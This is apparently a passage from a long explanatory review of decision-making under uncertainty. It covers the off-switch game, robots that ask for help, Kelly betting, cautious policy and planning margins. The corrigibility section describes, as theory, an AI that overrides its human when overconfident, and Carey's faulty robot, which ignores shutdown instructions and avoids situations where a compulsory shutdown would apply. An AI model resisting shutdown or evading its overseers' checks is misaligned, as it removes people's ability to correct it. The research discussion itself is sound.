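An agent can also check a plan by asking someone who knows more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the plan's value to her, with switching off worth 0. If she allows the plan exactly when it is good for her, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain over the better of the other two options is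 the value of perfect information.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and +90, it is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a difference of only 0.5.

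The more confident robot still gains by asking, but so little that a small drawback to asking or a few mistakes would cancel the gain. Neth gives the example of a noisy channel on which Rob may mishear yes as no. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer is fixed, whatever the hotel's value. The less confident Rob should then ask as long as fewer than about 31% of answers are wrong, while the more confident Rob should stop asking once more than about 1.2% are. If the more confident Rob's 90% estimate is too high, it will override Alice when it should have listened.

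Sometimes the robot is right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their analysis to any robot beliefs and any kind of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

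An agent can also be too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. They concluded that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The basic result requires that the robot share the human's goals, that asking be free, and that the human know at least as much as the robot about whether the plan is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the last assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only her AI assistant knows which system the deletion code suits.

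Running old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code loses 5 on the old system and gains 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average gain of 1. The average gain rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Here an agent with accurate beliefs does better by sometimes acting alone, because it knows whether the code is old or new and the human doesn't.

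The robot must also value information. Neth sets out the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's decision if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it.

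*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raised a more basic objection, that the robot may have the wrong beliefs about what could be valuable. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. Only the human knows which case holds. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the bad case at +54 instead of −50.

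A faulty machine prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing the human tells it about which case holds can change its choice. For the same reason, it ignores an instruction to shut down. It meets the bad case 5% of the time and so loses 2.5 on average, more than it could ever gain. It may be suitably unsure which case it is in, but it is certain of its reward function, which contains the error.

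Carey's objection applies to any check that an agent can choose to skip, because the agent decides whether the check is worthwhile using the same beliefs that the check would test. A possible remedy is to make the check compulsory. When Carey hard-codes the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. The payoff is 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, a faulty machine will avoid the situations where the instruction applies if it finds a way. Compulsory checks also waste time and money when the agent was right.

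### Robots that ask for help

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for such cases called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

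The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. The researchers labelled the right option in 400 example scenarios and checked the model's score for it. For a target of 85%, they set the cut-off so that the right option met it in slightly more than 85% of the examples. If new scenarios come from the same distribution, the right option will be in the set at least about 85% of the time, and the person can pick it out.

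The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the robot may then have to ask for help more often. With Google's PaLM 2, the robot needed help in 67% of kitchen scenarios. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained, the robot's plans were still right 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios. Using past results to adjust the model's confidence corrected its overall level but couldn't make the model better at telling good options from bad ones.

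In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. Without help, it succeeded in 38% of trials. With KnowNo and a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which treated the model's probabilities as accurate, asked at 87% of steps with the same target.

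The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, as Alice does in the basic off-switch game, and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. In the kitchen, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo also applies the same target to every scenario, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. The reasoning behind the success threshold implies that a robot should be quicker to ask before microwaving a bowl that might be metal than before putting a toy doughnut in the wrong place.

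Much of the later work tries to reduce unnecessary questions. *LBAP* (2024) added an estimate of whether each action is feasible, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tuned the language model so that the robot would need help less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) first estimates what the person might want, then how well each possible action fits. The robot can then distinguish an unclear request, which it can clarify by asking, from a task it doesn't yet have the skill to do.

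In tasks with many steps, an early action can change what the robot faces later. Ren and colleagues handled this by treating each whole sequence of steps as a single example. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the method assumes new cases are interchangeable with the calibration cases, which is less plausible in such tasks.

*INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to recognise when a robot needs help from how its uncertainty changes over time, and uses conformal prediction only as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking for help by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed. A step where the robot seems hesitant therefore justifies asking only to the extent that asking at such steps improves the final result.

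## How much to stake on a plan

An agent that goes ahead with a plan must also decide how much to stake on it. Staking everything gives the highest average gain, because each extra dollar staked on a plan above the success threshold adds to that average. But an agent that stakes everything every time goes broke at its first failure. The best stake is only part of what the agent has, and its size depends on how likely the agent thinks success is.

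### The Kelly fraction

Suppose an agent faces a long series of similar bets and stakes a fraction f of its wealth on each. A win pays b for every unit staked, and a loss takes the stake. Each win then multiplies the agent's wealth by 1 + bf, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If it wins a share p of n bets, its final wealth is:

starting wealth × (1 + bf)^(pn) × (1 − f)^((1 − p)n)

The logarithm of the total growth, divided by n, is the log growth per bet:

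g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

A log growth of 0.02 means that wealth grows by about 2% per bet. Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which is where pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying this out and simplifying gives:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the idea in 1956, and gamblers and investors call this stake the Kelly fraction. The stake is zero when p is 1/(1 + b), the success threshold for a bet that gains b or loses 1. Above the threshold, the stake rises linearly with confidence. At even odds (b = 1), each extra percentage point of confidence adds two percentage points to the stake.

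Suppose a bet pays even odds and the true chance of winning is 60%. The table shows what happens to agents with different beliefs about that chance if each starts with $1,000 and follows Kelly's formula.

| Believed chance | Stake | Log growth per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | $1,000 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.015 | $4,500 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | $7,490 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.002 | $783 |
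| 80% | 60% | −0.085 | $0.21 |

The agent that believes it has a 70% chance of winning is right that the bet is good, and it gains 8% per bet on average. It still tends to lose money, because gaining 40% and then losing 40% leaves it with 84% of what it had. A few very lucky runs keep the average high, but most do badly.

### Staking too much and staking too little

Small mistakes in either direction reduce growth by about the same amount. Staking 10% instead of 20% lowers log growth by 0.0051, and staking 30% lowers it by 0.0054. Large mistakes are worse when the agent is overconfident. An underconfident agent gives up at most 0.020 of log growth, by declining the bet, but the loss from overconfidence has no limit. Any stake above about 39% shrinks the agent's wealth in the long run, and an agent that is certain of winning stakes everything and loses it all the first time it is wrong.

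Underconfidence is only this safe if the agent can't bet against the plan. An agent that believed the plan had a 40% chance of success, and could bet on failure at even odds, would stake 20% on failure and have a log growth of −0.061. A stock trader can make this mistake by betting that a good company's shares will fall. The owner of the ice-cream stand can't bet against her own new site, so if she underrates it, she stays where she is.

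Staking too much can also reduce the growth of an investment. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) simulated a choice between a bond that pays 5% per period and a stock that is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third. Log growth is highest with about 20% in the stock. With 46% in the stock, it is 0.047, slightly less than the 0.049 from holding only the bond.

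*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains why the agent that believed 70% made no money. If the odds are fair, meaning that the bookmaker takes no cut, log growth is the distance between the odds and the truth minus the distance between the agent's belief and the truth. Distance here is relative entropy, a standard way to compare probabilities. An agent therefore makes money only if its belief is closer to the truth than the odds are. Even odds imply a 50% chance and the agent believed 70%, so both were ten points from the true 60% and the two distances were about equal.

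Grady and colleagues gave each of five AI language models a betting fund and the real odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model played the season five times. Every model lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. The models lost mainly because their predictions were less accurate than the odds, which also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%.

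The models' losses were worse because they sized their bets badly. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly fraction, but in nine runs the model used no principled rule to size its bets, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly fraction and never ran it. Kimi K2.5 once accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In one run, GPT-5.4 did better because it concluded that it couldn't beat the odds and cut its bets to pennies.

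### What errors in the estimate cost

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, worked out how much growth an agent loses when it can only estimate its chances. For bets at even odds with a true chance not far from 50%, they use an approximation:

log growth ≈ 2 × (edge² − error²)

The edge is the true chance minus 50%, and the error is the agent's estimate minus the true chance. If the agent declines the bet, growth is zero. An error of 5 percentage points reduces growth by about 0.005 per bet, and an error of 10 points reduces it by about 0.02, which cancels all the growth from a 10-point edge.

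Errors in the agent's estimate of its chances reduce its growth even if they average zero. With a 10-point edge, growth averages 0.020 per bet without errors, about 0.015 if the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 0.005 if the standard deviation is 10 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points and no edge, the agent loses about 1% per bet, because it bets only when it has overrated its chances.

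Losses grow with the square of the error because the growth curve is nearly flat around the best stake. A small error does very little harm, and doubling it roughly quadruples the loss. Aldous and Bruss show that the same holds on average for yes-or-no decisions, such as choosing between an indoor and an outdoor wedding venue, because larger errors change the choice more often and do more harm when they do.

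This rule doesn't cover unlikely events with very large consequences. It also fails near a tipping point. For example, if each person with a disease infects almost exactly one other, a tiny error in estimating that number can lead an agent to predict that an epidemic will die out when it will spread.

When two agents bet against each other, the more accurate one tends to win. Suppose one friend thinks an event has a 30% chance and another thinks 20%. They bet at odds that imply 25%, and they bet more the further apart their estimates are. If both friends' errors average zero, the one with the smaller average squared error tends to come out ahead.

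Aldous and Bruss also modelled two players who bet on their own skill, at equal stakes and only if both agree. If both knew exactly how good they were, they would never play, because the weaker one would refuse. When they have to estimate their skill, they play whenever each thinks it is the better player, so at least one of them is wrong. Averaged over opponents of all levels, the player who judges skill more accurately comes out ahead, because it turns down more of the games it would probably lose.

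The errors in that model average zero. A player that was also overconfident would accept extra games, mostly against stronger opponents, while an underconfident player would miss some games it should have won. The players also ignore the fact that an opponent that agrees to play must think it is the better player, which is a reason to be less confident.

### The dispute over "full Kelly"

Many gamblers stake only part of the Kelly fraction, often half, and some advise never going "full Kelly". Baker and McHale (2013) gave a mathematical reason for this in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*. Kelly's formula uses the true chance of winning, but a bettor has only an estimate. Baker and McHale modelled estimates scattered around the true chance and asked what share of the Kelly stake would give the best growth on average.

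Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reworked their example of an even-odds bet with a true chance of 70%. When the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best share is about half. At 5 points, it is nearly the full stake. Aldous and Bruss's approximation leads to a simple formula for the share:

best share = edge² / (edge² + variance of the errors)

This gives 50% in the first case and 94% in the second. Baker and McHale proved that the full Kelly stake is never best in their model if the bettor can bet on either side. They tested several ways of reducing the stake in simulations and on tennis betting data, and the reduced stakes did better than the full stake in both.

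Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, found that the method with the greatest returns allowed for errors in the probabilities and bet much less than standard Kelly. Aldous and Bruss were less sure that such an allowance always helps. In their model the bettor can decline a bet but can't take the other side, and in preliminary work they found it difficult to improve on full Kelly.

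The objection to Baker and McHale's argument is that a probability can already include the agent's uncertainty. The earlier plan had either a 30% or a 90% chance of success, with no way to tell which. Because expected log growth is linear in p, this plan has the same expected log growth at any given stake as one with a known 60% chance. At even odds, the agent should stake 20% on either. If its 60% estimate already reflects everything it is unsure about, the agent has no reason to cut the stake again for uncertainty.

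Baker and McHale's argument holds for a bettor with a raw probability estimate, while the objection holds for an agent whose probability is already calibrated.

Suppose an agent considers many even-odds bets whose true chances of winning average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its errors in estimating those chances have the same standard deviation. By the shrinkage formula, bets it estimates at 70% actually win about 60% of the time. If it stakes the full Kelly fraction for its raw estimate, 40% of its bankroll, it slowly loses money. It can instead stake 20%, either by halving the Kelly fraction or by correcting its estimate to 60% and staking the full Kelly fraction for that.

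*The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) makes this point and warns against doing both. An agent that corrected its estimate to 60% and then halved its stake would bet only 10%, and its growth would fall from 0.020 to 0.015. That mistake would still reduce growth much less than making no correction.

A bettor can take the correction from the odds. Morse shows that staking half the Kelly fraction is equivalent to staking the full fraction calculated from the average of her own probability and the one implied by the odds. With an estimate of 70% and even odds, that average is 60%. Half Kelly therefore suits a bettor who trusts the market as much as her own forecast. Bill Benter, who bet on horse races in Hong Kong, combined his computer's probabilities with the public's and still staked only part of the Kelly fraction. Li would call this shrinking twice if the combined probabilities were calibrated,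 but Benter couldn't be certain that they were.

An agent that doubts its calibration should stake less if its estimate of a plan's chance of success is more likely to be too high than too low. This is usually true of a plan it picked because it looked best. But if the agent thinks its estimate of 60% is as likely to be ten points too low as ten points too high, its average estimate is still 60%, so the doubt alone is no reason to stake less.

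One half is not necessarily the right share for everyone. Li argues that it is the upper limit for a trader whose forecasting model is as complex as her data can support, and that a trader with a simpler model may be able to stake more. The argument depends on Li's assumptions about markets. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes staking a fraction as a simple method that works well when estimates are wrong, but leaves the bettor to choose its size based on circumstances and taste for risk.

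Some people stake less because they dislike large swings, even if they trust their estimates completely. In the 60% example, three losses in a row cost a full Kelly bettor 49% of her wealth and a half Kelly bettor 27%. Half Kelly still keeps about three-quarters of full Kelly's growth. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) derives half Kelly from risk aversion (a dislike of variation in how well things turn out) rather than from doubt about the forecast.

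### When the Kelly stake is too small

An agent can be almost certain of success and still stake very little. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, consider a bet that nearly always gains 1 for each unit staked but rarely loses 100. However unlikely that loss is, the Kelly stake stays below 1% of wealth, because a stake of 1% or more would wipe the agent out if the loss occurred. If there is no limit to how much the bet can lose, the Kelly stake is zero.

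Hsieh and colleagues compare this with a bettor who relies only on past results. If the loss happens one time in a thousand, there is about a 95% chance that fifty past results include no loss. She would then conclude that she can't lose and should stake everything. They think her conclusion is closer to common sense. But if the loss can happen, it would eventually leave her owing 99 times what she had, so here the tiny stake seems wiser.

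Their argument is stronger when the terrible loss exists only in the agent's model. In their example, returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of any loss is about one in 30,000. The best stake is about 90% of wealth when calculated from a million simulated results, but zero when calculated from the exact distribution, because a normal distribution allows losses of any size. Someone who buys shares with her own cash can't lose more than she paid, so a model that allows unlimited losses would make her far too timid.

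### Plans that don't work like bets

Kelly's argument depends on a long series of bets. A company that will build one factory and then close can't count on good and bad luck evening out, so its stake should depend on how much each outcome matters to it. But few plans are that isolated. A family that buys a house once will take many other risks with the same savings, so the Kelly fraction can still be a useful guide to how much to risk at once.

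Many plans also require a fixed stake. Suppose moving to the new site would take 40% of the stand owner's savings, and she would either double that money or lose it. With a 60% chance of success, she would like to stake 20%, but she can't rent half a site. Staking 40% would make her expected log growth slightly negative, so she should move only if her chance of success is above about 60.3%. If the move took 80% of her savings, she would need a chance above 73%. The chance she needs rises with the size of her stake, so a partner who paid half the cost would lower it.

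Kelly's formula also assumes that doubling the stake doubles the gain, but spending twice as much on a stand rarely brings in twice as many customers. Similarly, Benter had to limit his bets because large ones changed the odds against him.

Some losses don't reduce what the agent can stake next time. A researcher who spends a week on a failed grant application has as many weeks to spend next year. She can go by the average gain and apply whenever her chance is above the success threshold. If she is overconfident, she wastes some weeks but can't run out of them. With other plans, the agent can lose more than it staked. A builder who puts 5% of his wealth into a bridge may lose his whole business if the bridge falls, so he should count the business as part of his stake.

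## How strongly to act, how far ahead to plan and how much margin to keep

Once an agent has chosen a plan and how much to risk on it, it has to decide how strongly to act, how many steps to fix in advance and how much room to leave for error. These choices depend on how well it can predict the effects of its own actions and the changes around it.

### How strongly to act

Suppose the stand owner has 100 portions of ice cream that will melt by evening, and each pack of leaflets she hands out brings in 10 customers on average. If she were sure of that figure, she would hand out ten packs. But the true figure is equally likely to be 5 or 15. With ten packs, she would either get 50 customers and waste half the ice cream, or get 150 and turn 50 away.

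The economist William Brainard worked out in 1967 what to do in such cases. Let T be the target, u the strength of the action, and b and v the mean and variance of the effect of each unit of action. If the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, the average harm is:

(T − bu)² + vu²

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the unpredictability that the action itself adds, which grows as the agent acts more strongly. The sum is smallest where its slope, −2b(T − bu) + 2vu, is zero. That gives:

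u = bT / (b² + v)

An agent certain of the effect would choose T/b, so uncertainty multiplies the action by b²/(b² + v). With b = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 cuts the action to 80%, and a standard deviation of 1 cuts it to half. The stand owner's standard deviation is half her mean, so she should hand out eight packs instead of ten. She will bring in 80 people on average instead of 100, but the average squared miss falls from 2,500 to 2,000.

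Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, applied the principle to a central bank that raises interest rates to bring inflation back to its target. The bank can see how far inflation is above target but doesn't know how strongly interest rates affect it, so it should correct part of the overshoot now and more later. If the overshoot would otherwise be permanent, and the bank corrects 80% of what remains each time, then on average 20% is left after the first step and 4% after the second. The corrections eventually add up to the same total as a single full-strength response, so an agent that can act repeatedly may take smaller steps without doing less overall.

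Doubt about outside events has no such effect. If the owner knows that each pack brings in exactly 10 people, but the weather will add or remove 30 at random, this adds 900 to the average squared miss however many packs she hands out, so she should still hand out ten. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the agent can act as if its best forecast were certain to come true. Martin traces the principle to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s. The principle requires the harm to grow with the square of the miss. If turning people away did more harm than wasting ice cream, uncertain weather would be a reason to hand out fewer leaflets.

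An agent may also be unsure how big the problem is, because its data are noisy. It should then shrink its estimate and respond fully to the smaller one. Ferrara (2025), in *Cautious Monetary Policy*, found that when economic forecasts are less certain, the US Federal Reserve changes interest rates less in response to a given change in inflation or economic activity. Ferrara explains this with a model in which the bank sees only a noisy signal of economic shocks. Doubt about how much interest rates affect the economy could produce the same pattern, so the finding doesn't show which kind of doubt makes the bank cautious.

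Overconfidence and underconfidence can both do harm here. An owner who is sure that each pack brings in 10 people hands out ten packs, for an average squared miss of 2,500. One who thinks the figure could be 0 or 20 hands out five, for an average squared miss of 3,125, so underconfidence does more harm in this case. But the harm from underconfidence is capped at 10,000, the squared miss from handing out nothing, while the harm from overconfidence has no limit. If each pack actually either drove away 10 people or brought in 30, handing out ten would give an average squared miss of 40,000.

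An agent that overestimates its own effectiveness can act too weakly. If the owner needs 100 customers and is convinced that each pack brings in 20, she hands out five packs and gets only about 50 customers. When the target is fixed, overestimating the average effect often makes an agent more timid, whereas overprecision (being too certain of the estimate) makes it bolder.

### When doubt calls for stronger action

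Central bankers often appeal to Brainard's principle. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) quotes Mario Draghi, who said as president of the European Central Bank that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." But the paper also reviews cases in which doubt calls for larger steps, even when the aim is not to learn from them.

An agent may be unsure how long a problem will last, a case Ulf Söderström studied in 2002. Suppose harm is measured by the square of a problem's size, and a problem of size 1 will stay at size 1 if left alone. Its squared size next time is then also 1. If the problem is instead equally likely to vanish or double, its average size is still 1, but its average squared size is 2. Leaving part of the problem for later now does more harm on average, so the agent should fix more of it right away.

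*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank, points out that Brainard's model can't show this effect because it covers only one period. In a small model of the Australian economy, taking account of uncertainty about the model's parameters made the best response to most shocks somewhat stronger. The difference was small compared with the caution that most central banks practise, and the paper warns that a different model could change this result. On this evidence, Brainard's argument doesn't justify central banks' caution, though they may have other good reasons for it.

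Stronger action can also make sense for an agent that prepares for the worst case instead of the average. Marc Giannoni found in 2002 that a central bank that does this may respond more strongly to shocks, because it fears what will happen to output and inflation if it responds too little. Gadi Barlevy argued in 2011 that the result depends on the situation. In the leaflet example, the owner could miss her target by 60 people if she hands out Brainard's eight packs. With ten, she misses by 50 either way, which is the smallest worst case possible, so she should hand out ten. But if the leaflets might put people off, handing out any makes the worst case worse, so she should hand out none.

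Caution can also backfire when other people anticipate it. In the model that Dupraz and colleagues use, inflation depends partly on what the public expects. Suppose a shock would lower inflation by 1 percentage point, and the bank follows Brainard and offsets only 80% of any shortfall. If people expected inflation to be on target, it would end up 0.2 points too low. But they know the bank will offset only part of the shortfall, so they expect low inflation, which pushes inflation down further.

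In a simple version of the model, people end up expecting inflation to be 0.25 points below target. The bank then faces a shortfall of 1.25 points and offsets 80% of it, which is 1 point. A bank that ignored its doubts would act just as strongly, yet inflation is still 0.25 points too low. Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though that banker would overreact to shocks that nobody foresaw. The argument doesn't apply to the stand owner, because her customers don't respond to how many leaflets they expect her to hand out.

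### How far ahead to plan

To plan several steps ahead, an agent needs a model of what each step will lead to. If the model is slightly wrong, the errors build up, because each prediction starts from the one before. But an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for any later consequences.

In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the combined cost of short-sightedness and model error, which Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate. An agent estimates from experience where each action leads, then chooses the actions that look best over a horizon of H steps. The results actually matter over a longer horizon, H*. (Strictly, the agent gives gradually less weight to later rewards, and H is the effective length of that weighting.) If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and ε measures the possible error in the model, the agent's loss is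 very probably no more than:

(H* − H) + 2εH(H − 1)

The first part of the limit is the loss from being short-sighted, which falls by 1 for every step the agent adds. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty model, which grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The limit is lowest when the horizon H is about 1/(4ε), or 25 steps if ε is 0.01. Because ε shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data halves ε and raises that horizon to about 50 steps.

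These figures minimise an upper limit on the loss, so the horizon that minimises the loss itself may differ. But in simulations by Khetarpal and colleagues on a small random problem, the agent also did best with a longer horizon when it had more samples of each action. Reliable knowledge from related tasks had the same effect, which suggests that an agent can justifiably plan further ahead as it gains experience.

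The agent must also decide how many steps to fix in advance. Say the stand owner can book weekly deliveries early. Each early booking saves her $50 if her plans haven't changed by then and costs her $50 if they have. The success threshold applies to each booking separately. If b is the benefit of a useful step and c is the cost of a wasted one, fixing a step in advance is worthwhile when p, the chance that the plan still holds, is high enough:

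p ≥ c / (c + b)

Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, derive the same rule for AI agents that work on long tasks. It assumes that fixing one step early doesn't change the value of fixing another.

The chance that a plan still holds falls quickly with its length. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves that if each step of a robot's plan goes right with probability at most r, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability at most rⁿ. Suppose the owner's plans have a 90% chance of surviving each week. Her threshold is 50%, because b and c are equal. The chance that her plans still hold is 53% after six weeks and 48% after seven, so she should book six weeks ahead.

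| Believed chance of surviving each week (true chance 90%) | Weeks booked | Chance the plan lasts that long | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 73% | $94 |
| 90% | 6 | 53% | $122 |
| 95% | 13 | 25% | $21 |

If she believes the weekly chance is 95%, she books thirteen weeks ahead, although a plan that long survives only about a quarter of the time. This leaves her worse off than believing 80% would, even though 80% is further from the truth. The first few weeks bring a large gain, and an underconfident owner still gets most of it, while an overconfident owner loses much of it by booking the later weeks too.

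Small errors in estimated reliability matter more when steps are very reliable. An agent that believes each step is 99% reliable when it is actually 98% reliable commits to 68 steps in advance instead of 34. Longer plans make sense when abandoning them does little harm. If a cancelled delivery cost the owner only $25, her threshold would fall to one in three, and she should book ten weeks ahead.

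An agent can plan many steps ahead, take only the first and then plan again. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test of how far ahead such an agent should look. The researchers varied only its planning horizon and left its model unchanged. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps, depending on the task. With a horizon of 20 steps instead of the usual 6, the agent did 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the four tasks, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. So even an agent that replans after every step can do worse if it looks too far ahead with a faulty model.

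The right horizon can also vary within a task, because a model may be accurate only in familiar situations. Several recent methods train an agent on simulated runs and end each run according to the model's uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the fixed limit on length, so runs can stay long where the model is reliable. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) keeps a maximum length and stops early if the uncertainty passes a threshold. In *WIMLE* (2026), a model that accounts for its uncertainty remained stable in runs of up to 40 steps on a hurdles task. The researchers still capped most runs at 8 steps, because longer ones took more computation and brought diminishing returns.

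These methods depend on the agent judging its uncertainty correctly. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, simulated an agent that tracked a chaotic system with a fixed budget of measurements. It decided when to measure by estimating how long each forecast would stay accurate. When its estimates were about right, forecasts exceeded the permitted error 10% of the time. When the agent used the same forecasts but thought that errors grew about three times faster than they did, it measured too often and used up its budget, and the figure rose to 63%.

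Replanning also takes time. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) compares how long it takes to plan a route among moving obstacles with how long the route stays usable. The route expired before the planner finished in 0.6% of cases on one map and in about 11% on two others. An agent that restarts its planning each time this happens can get stuck at its starting point. It would do better with a plan prepared in advance for a range of starting times.

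### How much margin to keep

Margin is the extra room an agent leaves in case its forecasts are wrong. Suppose a robot must keep its chance of hitting a person to at most 1% as it passes her. If the errors in its forecast of her position are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 cm, it needs a margin of about 93 cm on top of the space their bodies take up. A robot that assumes a standard deviation of 20 cm leaves only 47 cm, and its real chance of a collision is 12%. One that assumes 80 cm leaves 186 cm, and may refuse to pass through a gap that is wide enough.

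*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) argues that forecasts of pedestrians' movements should be calibrated when a robot uses them to plan. The paper's planner also keeps the robot a fixed minimum distance from people, which gives some protection even when the forecast is overconfident.

People don't always do what a robot's model predicts, so no single level of trust in the model suits every moment. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) designed a robot that adjusts its margin as it moves. "Confidence" here means how much the robot trusts its model of a person, rather than its chance of success.

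The robot is a small four-rotor drone that crosses a room where someone is walking. It models the person as heading straight for a known place. A number called β sets how closely the robot expects the person to follow this model. When β is high, the forecast is a narrow band along the straight line to that place. When β is zero, the forecast gives every direction equal probability.

The robot starts by checking how well its model predicted her latest movement. Suppose she can step in five directions and the robot considers two values of β, initially treating them as equally likely. The high value gives a 92% chance to the direct step and 2% to each of the others, while the low value gives 20% to all five. The probability of the high value rises from 50% to 82% if she takes the direct step and falls to 9% if she steps in any other direction. The real system considers about ten values and gives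 older movements less weight, so its confidence in the model can recover as well as fall.

Next, the robot forecasts where she might be at each future moment, weighting each value of β by its probability. After a surprising step, low values of β get more weight, so the forecast spreads out. The robot then plans a path and rejects any point where the forecast implies more than a 1% chance of a collision, allowing for its own steering errors. A wider forecast usually rules out more points near her, so the robot passes further from her. It repeats these steps as it flies.

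The 1% limit applies to each moment, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the robot to change course as its forecasts improve.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying past them. They compared the adaptive robot with one that always trusted its model and one that hardly trusted it. When people walked straight to their destination, as the model assumed, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people headed for a place the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

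In the researchers' illustration of the spill, the robot with high confidence in its model didn't change course and came dangerously close to the person. The robot with very low confidence made large detours, but across the recorded walks these didn't make it safer than the adaptive robot. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the quadcopter, so the test doesn't show how the method works when a person and a robot try to avoid each other.

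Noticing a bad forecast early can matter as much as the size of the margin. Nakamura and Bansal (2022) applied this idea to self-driving cars in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. In one scenario, another car makes a U-turn that wasn't in the forecast. A self-driving car that keeps relying on the forecast detects the danger too late and crashes. One that widens its forecast when the other driver does something unlikely detects the danger two seconds earlier and stops before the line. Nakamura and Bansal warn that preparing for every movement the other car could physically make can be too cautious.

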